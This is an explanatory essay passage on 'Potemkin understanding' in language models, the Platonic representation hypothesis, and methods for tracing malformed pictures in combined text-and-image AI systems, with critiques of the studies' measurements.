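The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when producing an example of it, 40% when editing one, and about 28% when classifying one. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

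*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* criticises the doubling and, more importantly, the lack of a human comparison. Students often memorise a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition isn't a reliable keystone for people either. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. (The post halves the figures for all three tasks, but the paper says that it doubled only the classification scores, so the failure rates for producing and editing examples really were 40%.)

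The formal definition is also very strict, because a single mistake makes f differ from f*. A model that answered each question correctly 95% of the time, with random slips, would have an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 40 questions, even though the cause would be unreliability rather than a false concept. Failure rates of 40% are too high to dismiss as occasional slips, but they don't show whether a model had the wrong rule or applied the right one badly.

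Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether it was an example. The second answer contradicted the first 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. This suggests that GPT-4o's errors often didn't come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. But reasoning didn't remove the inconsistency in general. When the models graded their own answers to questions they had written, o3-mini's grades conflicted with its answers 33% of the time, against 23% for GPT-4o.

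The poem that fails to rhyme is comparable to the six-fingered hand. Both are polished, and both break a simple rule that covers several parts at once. But the language model can also define the rhyme scheme correctly, while an ordinary image generator can't state how many fingers a hand has. Potemkin understanding is therefore a mismatch between two abilities, whereas a malformed hand is a failure of one. To find the same mismatch in an image model, researchers would need to test its knowledge separately, for example by checking whether it can tell normal hands from altered ones.

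An image model that could recognise good hands but not reliably draw them would resemble people, who can recognise great prose that they could never write, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes. This gap between recognising and producing also seems to be growing in language models. *UQ* (2025) found that from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, the ability to judge answers to hard questions improved faster than the ability to produce them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported the reverse pattern for many tasks, so neither pattern looks like a fixed property of generative models.

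### Do image and language models converge?

It would matter less that image models and language models learn from different data if both ended up with the same internal description of the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as networks become larger and better, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces both pictures and sentences.

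To measure agreement, they took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and compared which items each model treated as similar. For item i, let A(i) be the k pictures whose activations are nearest to those of picture i, and B(i) the k captions nearest to caption i. The score is

average of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Suppose k is 10 and the picture shows a hand holding a cup. If two of the ten pictures nearest to it have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its own caption, the picture scores 0.2. With about 1,000 picture-caption pairs, the score expected by chance would be roughly 0.01.

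Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Those scores are far above chance, but the researchers acknowledged that it is unclear how to interpret them. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

Later criticism has focused on how similarity between models is measured. Some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common, which can look like convergence. The scores also depend on how many items are compared. In a collection of 1,000 varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a hand with a cup may be any pictures of people drinking, so the two models need to agree only on broad topics. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours would be other hands in nearly the same position, which few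 captions would distinguish.

This kind of agreement is therefore weak evidence about the errors that people notice in pictures. "A hand holding a cup" describes a hand with five fingers and one with six equally well. Two models could agree perfectly about which scenes are alike and still represent fingers or depth in completely different ways. The vision models in the comparison were also built to recognise images, not generate them, so the evidence about image generators is indirect.

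### Systems that write and draw

Many image generators are now combined with language models. In some products, a language model rewrites the user's request and sends the new prompt to an image model. In others, such as Qwen-Image, the language model's activations go directly to the diffusion model. OpenAI described ChatGPT-4o's image generation as part of the same network that writes its text.

In these systems, the same product can give a correct description and a wrong picture, as ChatGPT did with the leaky cup and its missing liner. Someone who read only the reply might credit the system with an understanding of cups that the picture seems to contradict. The malformed picture can be treated as a possible case of Potemkin understanding, because there is a definition to compare it with. However, the mismatch could also arise because one component failed to pass information to another, not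 because either lacked knowledge.

Suppose the prompt asks for a left hand holding a cup by its handle, with all five fingers visible, and the picture is wrong. With access to the components, researchers could trace the error:

| Check | Result | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rewritten prompt | It says "right hand" | The language model |
| Probe the activations sent to the image model | They don't distinguish left from right | The connection between the models |
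| Keep those activations and change the starting noise | One picture in ten has six fingers | Unreliable drawing |
| Keep those activations and change the starting noise | Nearly every picture has six fingers | The image model's knowledge of this grip, or misleading input |
| Compress a photograph of a normal hand and decode it | The fingers merge | The autoencoder |

Qiu and colleagues did something like the second check when they tried and failed to recover the intended depth map from a language model's activations. The diffusion model in that system could have drawn the wrong arrangement because it never received the right one, and it might still have been able to draw the scene correctly.

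These checks are harder when a single network produces both text and pictures, because there is no clear point at which to inspect what one part passes to the other. Researchers would have to find the activations that encode "left hand" while the network writes, and test whether the same activations influence the picture. With closed systems such as ChatGPT, outsiders can usually only vary the prompt, repeat the request and compare the reply with the picture. These tests can show whether an error is systematic, but they seldom show which part of the system caused it.
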